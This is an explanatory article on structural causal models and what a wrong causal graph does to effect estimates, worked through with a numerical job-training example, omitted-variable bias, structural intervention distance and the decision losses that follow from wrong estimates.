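# Causal reasoning with a wrong causal graph: effects on estimates and interventions, sparsity penalties, domain randomisation, and the limits of certification

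## What is a structural causal model, and how can it be wrong?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that give each variable in a system as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything else that affects it. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The geneticist Sewall Wright drew precursors of these graphs in 1921, and economists worked on the equations in the 1940s. The present theory comes mostly from work in the 1990s by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and by the philosopher Peter Spirtes and his colleagues. Epidemiologists, economists and machine-learning researchers now use it.

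People build structural causal models (SCMs) to predict what an action would do, often from data collected when nobody was taking that action. An ordinary statistical model only describes the data. An SCM adds assumptions about what causes what, which make the prediction possible but can be wrong. If an arrow in the causal graph is missing or points the wrong way, the predicted effect can be wrong no matter how much data there is.

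### Seeing X and setting X

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find good work whether or not they enrol. A plain comparison of participants with everyone else therefore mixes the effects of the programme and of motivation.

Here is a small version with numbers. Let Z be a person's motivation, X the amount of training they take, M the skill they come out with and Y their later income, each as a distance from its average in arbitrary units. Suppose the true equations are:

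- Z = noise of variance 1
- X = 0.8Z + noise of variance 0.36
- M = X + noise of variance 1
- Y = 0.8M − 0.3X + 0.6Z + noise of variance 0.36

The four noise terms are independent of one another. Training raises skill, which raises income. Training also lowers income directly (the −0.3) because it takes time away from paid work. The graph has five arrows: Z → X, X → M, M → Y, X → Y and Z → Y.

One extra unit of training (X) raises M by 1, which raises Y by 0.8. The extra training also lowers Y directly by 0.3, so the total effect of X on Y is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

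In the records alone, income rises by 0.98 per unit of training, almost twice the effect of the training itself. X has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and its covariance with Z is 0.8, so a person with one more unit of training than average also has, on average, 0.8 more units of motivation, which adds another 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to income.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X. If a lottery assigned the training, X would be independent of Z, and average income would rise by 0.5 per unit of X.

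The spread of incomes also differs between the two groups. With Gaussian noise, income has mean 0.98x and variance about 1.13 among people *seen* with X = x, and mean 0.5x and variance 1.36 among people *set* to X = x. Income varies more in the second group because it includes people of every level of motivation. The two distributions would be the same if motivation had no influence on training, or no influence on income except through training.

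The model assumes that an intervention leaves the other lines unchanged. This assumption is called autonomy or modularity, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients behave or how they report their outcome. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, give the example of an experiment that is meant to knock out one gene but also disturbs others. They suggest modelling the experiment as an intervention on all the genes it directly affects.

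### From the graph to a formula

If the noise terms are independent, the graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes (its "parents"):

p(z, x, m, y) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(m | x) · p(y | m, x, z)

Setting X from outside removes the factor for X and fixes x wherever else it appears:

p(z, m, y | do(x)) = p(z) · p(m | x) · p(y | m, x, z)

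This is the truncated factorisation. Records can supply every factor that remains, which is how data without any intervention can yield a prediction about one. Summing over m and z gives the formula for Y alone, and the ordinary conditional distribution is worth putting next to it:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z)

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

The two lines differ only in their weights: the first uses the distribution of motivation in the whole population, and the second uses its distribution among people who took that much training.

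The first line is a case of the parent adjustment formula. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) uses the general form, which takes how Y depends on X with the parents of X held fixed and averages the result over the parents' distribution. If Y is a parent of X in the graph, the formula is p(y), because setting an effect does not change its cause. In the training example, Z is the only parent of X. With Z fixed at z, average income is 0.5x + 0.6z, and averaging over Z, whose mean is 0, leaves 0.5x. A linear regression of Y on X and Z also gives X a coefficient of 0.5.

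Adjusting for other sets of variables can sometimes give the same effect as adjusting for the parents, and any set that does so is a valid adjustment set. The best-known test, Pearl's backdoor criterion, requires that the set contain no effects of X and block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) points out that an advantage of parent adjustment is that the analyst needs to know only the direct causes of the treatment, not the whole graph. But the analyst takes that list of causes from an assumed graph, and the formula does not test whether the list is correct.

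### What a graph implies about the data

"Block" has an exact meaning, and it rests on three roles that a variable can play between two others.

- A **confounder** is a common cause: motivation affects both training and income.
- A **mediator** lies on the causal path: viral exposure leads to infection, and infection to a positive test.
- A **collider** is a common effect: a newsletter profiles people who took the training and people who landed good jobs.

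Holding a confounder or a mediator fixed removes the association that runs through it, whereas holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. For example, training and income might be unrelated in the population, but among people in the newsletter, those without training are there because of their good jobs, so training and income are negatively related within that group.

A path is any sequence of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables C blocks a path if C contains the middle variable of a chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D) on that path. C also blocks a path that has a collider on it if C contains neither the collider nor any of its effects. If C blocks every path between two variables, it *d-separates* them, and they are independent given C in any data that the graph could produce.

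In the training graph, X d-separates Z from M, because every path between them either passes through X as a chain or fork, or has Y as a collider. So once we know how much training someone took, knowing their motivation gives us no further information about their skill. This is the only conditional independence that the graph implies, because an arrow joins every other pair of variables.

Different graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. In the standard example, A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent given B, and imply no other independence. Independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, though further assumptions about the form of the equations sometimes can. Two other graphs are Markov equivalent to the training graph. One reverses Z → X, and the other reverses both Z → X and X → M. All three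 graphs imply that M is independent of Z given X, and imply no other independence. Z is not a parent of X in either alternative, so an analyst who used parent adjustment with one of them would not adjust for motivation.

### Errors in the graph and errors in the equations

A structural error is a mistake in the graph itself. There are five kinds:

- **A missing edge.** The analyst leaves out Z → X, believing that enrolment has nothing to do with motivation.
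- **An extra edge.** The analyst adds Z → M, as if motivation raised skill without any training.
- **A reversed edge.** The analyst draws X → Z, so that training makes people motivated.
- **An omitted common cause.** Family wealth affects both training and income, and appears nowhere in the graph. The assumption that there are no such variables goes by the name of causal sufficiency.
- **A wrong set of variables.** One node lumps together things with different effects, or stands for something that nobody can set in a well-defined way. Wang and colleagues cite obesity, in the sense of a body-mass index above 30, as a cause of heart disease. Diet, surgery and illness can all bring the index down, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

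A parametric error is a mistake in an equation that lists the right causes. For example, an analyst might fit a straight line when the effect of motivation on income flattens out, or estimate a coefficient as 0.4 when it is 0.6. More data and more flexible regression methods help reduce these errors.

Better regression methods do not help with a wrong graph. If the analyst leaves motivation out of the training example, the average of Y given X = x is exactly 0.98x. This is a straight line, and the residuals show no pattern that would suggest a bad fit. A better regression method would only estimate the same 0.98 more precisely.

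The same limit applies to *doubly robust* estimators, and the name invites a misunderstanding. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, review four of them for a treatment that a person either gets or does not get. Such an estimator fits two models on the same measured covariates W. One predicts the outcome from W. The other predicts the chance of treatment from W, known as the propensity score. The most familiar version begins with the predicted outcomes and then corrects them, using the prediction errors of the people who got the treatment, each divided by that person's estimated chance of getting it. Write μ and π for the true mean outcome under treatment and the true propensity given W, and μ̂ and π̂ for the fitted ones. In a large sample, the error that remains in the average outcome under treatment is the mean of

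(π − π̂)(μ − μ̂) / π̂

The untreated side has a matching term. Because the two models' errors are multiplied together, the product is zero if either model is right. In the two simulation studies by Zhang and colleagues, doubly robust methods protected better against misspecified models than single-model methods did. If both models are wrong, the product can be large. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) introduces the term "double fragility" for cases in which the correction makes the estimate worse.

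But μ and π are defined conditional on W. If W lacks a confounder, both fitted models can be exactly right and the product of their errors zero, yet the estimator converges to the association between treatment and outcome within levels of W, which is not the causal effect. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume throughout that every confounder is in the data. The guarantee therefore allows for an error in one of the two fitted models, but not for an error in the graph.

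Adjusting for more covariates can introduce bias. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested double machine learning, a method with a similar double protection that can pick control variables automatically from a long list. They ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 observations, a true effect of 1, and 100 candidate controls, of which 10 mattered. When the 10 were confounders, the method selected them and its estimates behaved as theory predicts, while a simpler selection method was badly biased. They then made the 10 into colliders, each sharing one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome, so that adjusting for them creates bias. The method still selected them, because they correlated strongly with the treatment and it could not distinguish them from confounders by correlation alone. It then did worse than the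 simpler method.

### Where assumed graphs come from

In medicine, researchers usually draw the graph from their own knowledge and reading. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The articles gave no evidence for the edges in 70% of the graphs and reported expert input for only 15%. In 54% of cases, the researchers did not adjust for the set of variables they should have used according to their own graph. Deng and Du did not check how much this changed the published effects, so the study is evidence of loose practice but does not by itself show that the results were wrong.

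Careful researchers also disagree about which variables to include. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a project in which researchers drew graphs for the same question twice, once from the literature and once with domain experts, and each version listed confounders that the other lacked. *Let's DAG in* cites an exercise in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and some found effects in opposite directions, partly because they put different variables in their models.

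Much of the difficulty of drawing a correct causal graph comes from the number of decisions involved. Tennant, Murray, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, found that the graphs available from health research had 12 variables on average. With 12 variables there are 66 pairs, and for each pair the researcher must decide whether there is an arrow and which way it points. A researcher with an independent 99% chance of getting each decision right would draw the whole graph correctly about half the time. Of the graphs Tennant and colleagues examined, 17% also had at least one node that combined several variables.

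Discovery algorithms infer the graph from data instead. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever some test fails to reject independence. A weak but real edge can therefore disappear in a small sample. The algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues explain that even when its assumptions hold, observational data from a linear model with Gaussian noise generally identify only a class of Markov equivalent graphs.

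A simulator has a causal graph too, since its code determines which quantities depend on which. If a robot simulator computes friction without using temperature, but friction in the real machine depends on temperature, the simulator's graph is missing the edge from temperature to friction.

Language models are the newest source of causal graphs, and so far an unreliable one. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on whether one variable directly causes another, using ordered pairs from six published graphs. The models accepted far too many pairs as direct causes, including 40.0% of indirect relations, 36.0% of reversed ones and 28.2% of the other pairs without an edge. In more than 80% of the mistakes on indirect and reversed pairs, the model reported confidence of 80% or higher. On the largest graph, with 186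 variables, an average of fewer than 2% of the proposed edges were in the reference graph. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so stronger systems may well do better, and the published graphs could themselves contain errors. Extracting a graph from a text that describes it is easier. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4, by now an old model, scored above 85 out of 100 on clean examples, while smaller models did much worse once the text contained noise.

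## What does a wrong edge do to an effect estimate?

How much a wrong edge harms an effect estimate depends on which edge is wrong and how the analyst computes the estimate from the graph. Two methods are common. Parent adjustment regresses Y on X and the direct causes of X. The path method regresses each variable in the graph on its assumed direct causes, multiplies the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y, and adds the products.

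In the training example, the path method gives 1 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as parent adjustment. In a linear model with the right graph and enough data, the two methods always agree. With a wrong graph, they often disagree, and sometimes they agree on a wrong estimate.

### The training example, one error at a time

Each row of this table corresponds to one mistake in the training graph. The entries are the two methods' estimates of the effect of training on income in a very large sample.

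| Mistake in the graph | Parent adjustment | Path method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z → X missing | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Z → Y missing | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| X → M missing | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| X → Y missing | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| M → Y missing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z → X reversed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| X → M reversed | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| M → Y reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z → M added | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z left out altogether | 0.98 | 0.98 |
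| A common effect C taken for a common cause | −0.25 | 0.10 |

(Reversing Z → Y or X → Y would create a loop, so those rows do not exist.)

If the analyst drops the edge from motivation to training (Z → X), training has no parents in the graph, so parent adjustment regresses income on training alone and gives 0.98. The path method still gives 0.5 because it never uses the equation for training, and its equation for income still includes motivation.

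Dropping Z → Y swaps the two results. Motivation is still a parent of training, so parent adjustment controls for it. The path method now regresses income on skill and training only, so training's direct coefficient picks up motivation's effect and moves from −0.3 to 0.18. The estimated total effect becomes 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98.

Dropping X → M does not change the parent-adjustment estimate, but it removes the path through skill. The path method then gives only the direct effect of −0.3, which makes a useful programme look harmful. Dropping X → Y lowers the coefficient on skill from 0.8 to 0.72. People with more skill have usually had more training, so the coefficient absorbs some of training's negative direct effect.

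Some mistakes in the graph don't affect the estimate of this effect. If M → Y is missing, the coefficient on training includes the whole 0.5. But the path method would then put the effect of skill on income at zero, when it is really 0.8.

Reversing X → M means assuming that skill leads people into training. Skill then becomes a parent of X, so parent adjustment compares people with the same skill but different amounts of training. This removes the benefit of training that comes through skill and leaves its direct negative effect. The path method also omits the route through skill, so both methods give −0.3.

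If Z → X is reversed, X has no parents in the graph, so parent adjustment adjusts for nothing. The path method also counts a false path from training through motivation to income, which adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the estimate. Both methods give 0.98.

If the two methods disagree by more than sampling noise can explain, then something in the linear model is therefore wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is right. The graph with Z → X reversed is Markov equivalent to the true one, so it fits the data equally well, but both methods are off by 0.48 when they use it.

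Parent adjustment needs the arrows into X to be right, and the table shows that only one of the five possible deletions makes its estimate wrong. Three of the five do so for the path method, which needs the equations between X and Y to be right.

### Where the 0.98 comes from

The error from leaving out motivation follows a general formula, usually called omitted-variable bias. Substitute the equation for skill into the equation for income, and the result is

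Y = βX + γZ + u

with β = 0.5, γ = 0.6 and a noise term u that is uncorrelated with X and Z. A regression of Y on X alone has the slope

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β + γ · Cov(X, Z) / Var(X) = β + γδ

where δ is the slope from a regression of Z on X. In the example δ = 0.8, so the bias is γδ = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The bias is zero if motivation has no effect on income except through training (γ = 0), or if motivation and training are uncorrelated (δ = 0). Otherwise, it has the same sign as γδ. If the programme had recruited the least motivated people instead, so that δ = −0.8, the same regression would give 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02, and an effective programme would appear to have almost no effect.

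δ is not a causal effect, since training does not change anyone's motivation here. It depends on how much of the variation in training comes from other sources. If the noise in X had variance 3.36 instead of 0.36, δ would fall to 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and the bias to 0.12. A lottery takes this to its limit, because it makes all the variation in training unrelated to motivation.

When the regression already includes other covariates, the formula still holds, but δ becomes the coefficient on X in a regression of Z on X *and those covariates*. As a result, adding a correct arrow to the graph can make the estimate worse if another arrow is still missing. Suppose the noise in X comes entirely from how near people live to the training centre, so that X = 0.8Z + 0.6D, where D is proximity and has variance 1. An analyst who has no data on motivation might adjust for proximity, because it is a cause of training.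 But among people who live equally near, all the remaining differences in training come from motivation, so δ rises from 0.8 to 1.25. The estimate then rises from 0.98 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.25, which is further from the true effect of 0.5.

### Adjusting for a common effect

The last row of the table concerns a variable that should not be in the adjustment set. Let C be a caseworker's score for each person, which rises with both training and income: C = X + Y + noise of variance 1. The analyst thinks C measures some prior advantage, draws it as a common cause of training and income, and adjusts for it along with motivation.

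Among people with given X and Z, income averages 0.5X + 0.6Z and has variance 1. The score supplies a second reading of income, since C − X equals income plus noise of the same variance. The best prediction therefore lies halfway between the two:

½(0.5X + 0.6Z) + ½(C − X) = −0.25X + 0.3Z + 0.5C

The coefficient on training is −0.25. If two people have the same score but different amounts of training, something else about them must offset that difference, and on average the one with more training has less income than their training would suggest. The path method gives 0.10, which is still only a fifth of the true effect. Its estimate is higher because the income equation also includes skill, which leaves less unexplained income for the score to account for.

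### Counting wrong edges and counting wrong effects

Researchers often compare causal graphs by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of pairs of variables whose edge differs between the two graphs. A missing, extra or reversed edge counts as one difference, so by this measure every single-edge error in the table is equally bad.

Peters and Bühlmann proposed counting wrong effects instead. Their structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which parent adjustment in the assumed graph can give the wrong distribution of the second variable after an intervention on the first. A pair counts if the result is wrong for at least one distribution that the true graph allows. Without this rule, the count would depend on the data, and every graph would give the right answers if all the variables happened to be independent.

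When a wrong graph can make an effect estimate wrong, in practice it mostly does. Peters and Bühlmann drew 20,000 pairs of random graphs, half with 5 variables and half with 20, and gave each true graph random linear coefficients. In every pair, the SID, which counts the effects that can be wrong, equalled the number that were wrong.

The training graph has four variables and so 12 ordered pairs. Three errors in it each give an SHD of 1, but their SIDs differ. The SID is 2 when Z → X is missing, because parent adjustment gets the effects of training on income and on motivation wrong. It is 5 when the same arrow is reversed, because the effects of motivation on the other three variables are also wrong. It is 0 when Z → M is added.

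Peters and Bühlmann's example has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and three outcomes, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. In the true graph, X₁ points to X₂, and both point to all three outcomes. They compare two assumed graphs that each have one wrong edge.

The first graph adds Y₁ → Y₂. Only the parents of Y₂ change, from X₁ and X₂ to X₁, X₂ and Y₁. In the true graph, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent once X₁ and X₂ are fixed, so adjusting for Y₁ as well changes nothing and the SID is 0.

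The second graph reverses X₁ → X₂, and eight of the 20 effects can go wrong:

- The effects of X₂ on the three outcomes are confounded, because X₁ is no longer a parent of X₂ and drops out of the adjustment.
- The effects of X₁ on the three outcomes lose whatever passes through X₂, because X₂ is now a parent of X₁ and the analyst holds it fixed.
- The effect of X₁ on X₂ comes out as zero, although it is real.
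- The effect of X₂ on X₁ comes out as non-zero, although there is none.

In a graph of this size, one wrong edge can corrupt at most eight effects. Changing one edge changes the parents of at most two variables, and each of those is the intervention variable in p − 1 ordered pairs, where p is the number of variables. One wrong edge can therefore corrupt at most 2(p − 1) of the p(p − 1) effects, a share of 2/p. In a graph with 12 variables, the average size that Tennant and colleagues found in health research, one reversed arrow can corrupt up to 22 of the 132 effects.

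A small SID does not bound the SHD. If the true graph has no edges and the assumed graph joins every pair of variables, the SHD is at its maximum but the SID is 0.

This follows from Peters and Bühlmann's main theorem, which states that the SID is zero exactly when the assumed graph contains every arrow in the true graph, and possibly more.

If the assumed graph is missing no true arrows, the assumed parents of X include all its true parents. They cannot include any effect of X, because the assumed graph already contains the true arrows leading from X to that effect, and an arrow back to X would create a cycle. Given its true parents, X is independent of every other variable it does not affect, so also adjusting for some of those variables introduces no bias.

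Now suppose the assumed graph omits the arrow from A to B, and this arrow is the only one with any strength. Setting B has no effect on A, but because A is not among the assumed parents of B, the analyst mistakes the association between them for an effect of B on A. In the training example, an analyst who drops Z → X would conclude that each unit of training raises motivation by 0.8.

A non-zero SID does not mean that the effect of interest is wrong, as the left-hand column of the table shows. The SID also assumes parent adjustment, so it can miss errors that other methods make. Dropping Z → Y gives an SID of only 1 (for the effect of income on motivation), yet it changes the path method's answer to the main question from 0.5 to 0.98. The count can also depend on which adjustment set is used. When Peters and Bühlmann recalculated it on dense five-variable graphs, using the smallest valid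 adjustment set instead of the parents, it stayed the same in about 70% of cases.

The choice between SHD and SID can reverse a ranking of discovery algorithms. With 40 variables and 100 observations, Peters and Bühlmann found that the PC algorithm made 22.6 edge errors on average, while a greedy search that assumes equal noise variances made 43.7. But the greedy search had the lower SID, at 37.2 on average. The PC algorithm returns a class of Markov equivalent graphs, and its SID ranged from 91.3 for the best graph in the class to 124.2 for the worst. A random graph that ignored the data had an SID of 119.1 and 378 wrong edges.

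The simulated data had equal noise variances, which favoured the greedy search. Still, the PC algorithm seems better at finding which variables are connected than which way the arrows point, and effect estimates need both. The extreme case is a chain of p variables, X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₚ. Its equivalence class includes the same chain with every arrow reversed, and using that reversed chain makes all p(p − 1) effects wrong.

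### What extra edges cost

If missing arrows cause bias and extra ones do not, an analyst might draw every arrow that seems possible. Peters and Bühlmann say that extra arrows cause only statistical problems, which more data can solve. The size of these problems depends on the method.

For parent adjustment in a linear model with Gaussian data, n people and q adjustment variables, the variance of the estimated effect is

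σ² / ((n − q − 3) · τ²)

Here σ² is the variance in income that X and the adjustment variables leave unexplained, and τ² is the variance in training that the adjustment variables leave unexplained. A false parent of X does not reduce τ², since X is independent of it given the true parents. It may reduce σ², if it helps to predict income. The only harm comes from the larger q. With 100 people, adjusting for 50 useless parents as well as motivation raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.25. With 10,000 people, the difference would be hard to notice.

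The path method pays more. When the analyst adds Z → M, the equation for skill includes both training and motivation, which are strongly correlated, and the data say less about how much each contributes. In large samples the variance of the whole effect estimate rises from 1.64/n to 2.78/n. The analyst would need about 1.7 times as many people for the same precision. (2.78/n is also the variance of parent adjustment in this example, so the extra arrow costs the path method exactly the advantage it had.)

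When the equations are not assumed to be linear, adjusting for extra variables requires a stronger assumption about smoothness. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (Ernest and Bühlmann, 2014) studies parent adjustment without assuming any form for the equations. The method fits a flexible regression of the outcome on X and the adjustment variables, then averages the fitted values over the adjustment variables in the data. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes between five and six times as much data, compared with four times in a linear model. Extra parents do not slow this rate if the regression function is smooth enough, but the smoothness required grows with the number of adjustment variables, and the function may not be that smooth in real data.

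Extra edges are harmless only if they respect the true causal order. Ernest and Bühlmann state that the adjustment set must contain all the parents of X and none of its descendants. An arrow to training from either skill or the caseworker's score breaks this condition. Neither arrow can appear in a graph that also keeps all the true arrows, because it would close a loop. The theorem about subgraphs therefore assumes that the graph respects the causal order, whereas an analyst who adjusts for everything in the dataset has no guarantee of excluding descendants of X.

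When the order of events is known, the variables that come before X are a safe set of candidates for its parents. Ernest and Bühlmann suggest treating those from the last few steps before X as its parents, going back far enough to include the real ones.

Even this requires that there are no hidden common causes. A collider between hidden causes, like those Hünermund and colleagues simulated, can create bias when the analyst adjusts for it, even if it comes before the treatment.

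### Simulations with damaged graphs

Ernest and Bühlmann also tested what happens when the graph is wrong in many places. They generated random graphs with 50 variables, either sparse (about 50 edges) or dense (about 200), with non-linear equations and 500 observations. They then removed some edges at random and added the same number of new ones. For 20 pairs of variables in each graph, they estimated the effect of one on the other at nine settings of the cause and compared the estimates with the true effects. They repeated this 100 times at each of six levels of error in the graph.

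In a separate test with the correct graph, the path method was slightly more accurate than parent adjustment because it uses more information. As the damage to the graph grew, parent adjustment improved relative to the path method, most clearly in sparse graphs. A version of the path method that uses only the routes from X to Y, and takes everything else from the data, did at least as well as the full version whenever the graph was wrong.

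The training table suggests why. Parent adjustment fails when the graph is wrong around X, while the path method can fail because of a break anywhere along the path. In a graph with 50 variables, a random error is much more likely to be somewhere along the path than around X.

The path method is also more sensitive to errors in the equations. In one example, Ernest and Bühlmann gave it the right graph but used equations that wrongly treated the effects of each variable's causes as additive. With 10,000 observations, its relative squared error was 6.239, compared with 0.013 for their version of parent adjustment.

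The experiment included only pairs with a real effect, so the results do not show how often a damaged graph produces an effect where none exists. It also combined edge removals with additions, so it cannot separate the effects of missing edges from those of extra ones.

In a later experiment on graphs estimated from data, the path methods were more accurate, at least in small samples, when the discovery algorithm skipped its final step of deleting weak edges and so left too many in the graph. This suggests a problem for sparsity penalties, which work by removing edges.

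Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, did separate the kinds of damage, though they measured something else. Their method explains the output of a trained neural network by dividing the credit among its inputs. It uses a causal graph of the inputs to pass credit back from an effect to its causes. One of their tests used simulated gene-expression data in which the genes that drive the process are known. The score measures how high the method ranks those genes, where 0 is a random ranking and 100 an ideal one. With the correct graph it scored 97.8. Michiels and colleagues then damaged a quarter, half or three quarters of the edges among the driving genes, and averaged the scores over five runs:

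| Damage to the edges | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

The added edges never created a loop or replaced a true edge, so these graphs all contained the true graph and had an SID of zero, in Peters and Bühlmann's terms. Michiels and colleagues suggest that the method learns a weight near zero for a false edge because there is no real dependence to fit, whereas fitting cannot restore a missing or reversed edge. Reversing edges did more harm than removing them at every level. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a reversed edge combines a missing arrow with an extra one that violates the causal order. Damage to the edges among background genes hardly affected the scores, which stayed between 96 and 98.

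These scores only measure how well a method ranks the genes, though. A method could double every effect and still rank the genes perfectly, so a score of 93.9 does not mean that the estimates were nearly right. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, but the theory is the better reason to believe that extra edges are safe.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated traffic scenes in which the numbers of signals, pedestrians and cars vary. The graph records which signal controls each car and which pedestrian is in the car's path.

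The first experiment measures error in effect estimates. The task was to predict whether a car would brake if all the pedestrians in its path were made to cross. One rival model had a causal graph but ignored which signals, pedestrians and cars were related, and trained on every combination of them in a scene. When the training scenes contained enough information to determine the answer, the model with the right relations consistently had lower squared error than its rivals, often by a factor of about 100. The experiment compares whole modelling approaches, so it doesn't show how much error a single wrong edge causes.

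The second experiment tests whether the algorithm can tell if the data and the graph determine an effect. The algorithm trains the model twice to fit the same data, once making the effect as small as possible and once as large as possible. If the two estimates agree, the effect is *identifiable*. After training on scenes with two cars, the algorithm correctly judged two kinds of effect in scenes with three. The estimates agreed for the effect of one car on another, but differed for an effect within a single car, where there was a hidden common cause.

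But the algorithm takes the graph as given. Suppose someone applied the same test to the training example with motivation left out and no hidden common cause declared. Every model that fits the records would give an effect of 0.98, so the gap would close and the test would return "identifiable". That result would be correct for that graph, but the estimate would be wrong by 0.48.

### How wrong can a plausible model be?

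Random damage to the graph shows what tends to happen. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2021) instead works out how large the error can get for linear models with Gaussian variables, when the fitted model must pass a basic check, reproducing the mean and variance of every variable.

The training example comes close to the worst case for three variables. Motivation Z and proximity D are uncorrelated, and both lead people to take more training X. Training has a correlation of 0.8 with motivation and 0.6 with proximity. Suppose an analyst draws the chain D → X → Z, with the second arrow reversed, so that living near the centre leads to training and training makes people motivated. The correlation a chain implies between its two ends is the product of the correlations between neighbours, so the analyst concludes that proximity and motivation have a correlation of 0.48, when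 the true value is 0. The model still gets every mean and variance right, because each regression in a chain reproduces the mean and variance of its own outcome.

A chain of three variables can imply a correlation of at most 0.5 between its two ends when they are actually uncorrelated. Let a and b be the correlations of the middle variable with the two ends, so the chain implies a correlation of ab between the ends. Because the ends are uncorrelated, they explain separate shares of the middle variable's variance, a² and b², so a² + b² ≤ 1. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 ≤ ½. The maximum occurs when a and b are both about 0.71.

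For longer chains it helps to picture each variable as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Uncorrelated variables are at 90°. The variables in between divide the turn from one end to the other into smaller steps, and the steps must add up to at least the full angle. The product of the cosines is largest when the steps are equal. With n variables there are n − 1 steps, so if the true correlation is r, the largest correlation that the chain can imply is

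(cos(arccos r / (n − 1)))^(n − 1)

Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss prove that no other graph with n variables can exceed this and still pass the check. For r = 0, the limit rises towards 1 as the chain gets longer.

| Variables in the chain | Correlation needed between neighbours | Largest implied correlation (Gaussian) | Largest implied correlation (two-valued) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
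| 4 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

(The second column is for the Gaussian case.)

The last column is for variables that take each of two values half the time. If the two ends of the chain are uncorrelated, they differ in half of all cases. Whenever they differ, at least one pair of neighbours must differ too, so the neighbours' chances of differing must add up to at least ½. The product of the neighbours' correlations is largest when this total is ½ and is spread evenly. Each pair then has a correlation of 1 − 1/(n − 1), and the product along the chain is (1 − 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which rises towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as the analyst adds variables. The limit of 1 therefore depends on variables that can change by small amounts.

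It seems that nobody would build a long chain of this kind except to mislead. The formula gives the maximum over all possible choices of intermediate variables, and an honest analyst does not choose variables to reach that maximum. A chain of ten needs correlations of about 0.98 between neighbours, which makes each variable almost a copy of the one before. With more ordinary correlations, the product shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer. Five variables with correlations of 0.5 between neighbours give a product of only 0.06.

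It is weaker for short chains, because an honest search can produce the same result as a dishonest one. Suppose the two ends are unrelated, and each candidate for the middle variable is a random mixture of ten independent factors, two of which are the ends. A candidate picked at random would typically imply a correlation of about 0.06 between the ends, positive or negative. The best of 20 candidates would imply about 0.18, and the best of 1,000 about 0.36. A researcher who looks through a large dataset for a mechanism, and keeps the variable that correlates most strongly with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, runs this search without meaning to mislead anyone.

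If one dataset contains both ends of the chain, a researcher can compute their correlation directly and compare it with the one the chain implies. In the proximity example, the direct correlation would be 0 instead of 0.48. This isn't possible when the chain comes from separate studies, such as one that links proximity to training and another that links training to motivation, because nobody has measured both ends on the same people. The product of the two correlations may then be the only estimate available.

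## What happens when a system acts on a wrong graph?

An error in an effect estimate causes a loss only if it changes a decision. Suppose an agency can give each person one extra unit of training at a cost of c, measured in the same units as income. The training actually adds 0.5 to income, so the agency should pay for it whenever c is below 0.5. An agency with a wrong graph compares c with its own estimate. Its loss per person is the value of the best decision minus the value of the decision it makes.

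| Cost of the training | Best decision | Loss if the estimate is 0.98 | Loss if the estimate is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Train | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Train | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Don't train | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Don't train | 0 | 0 |

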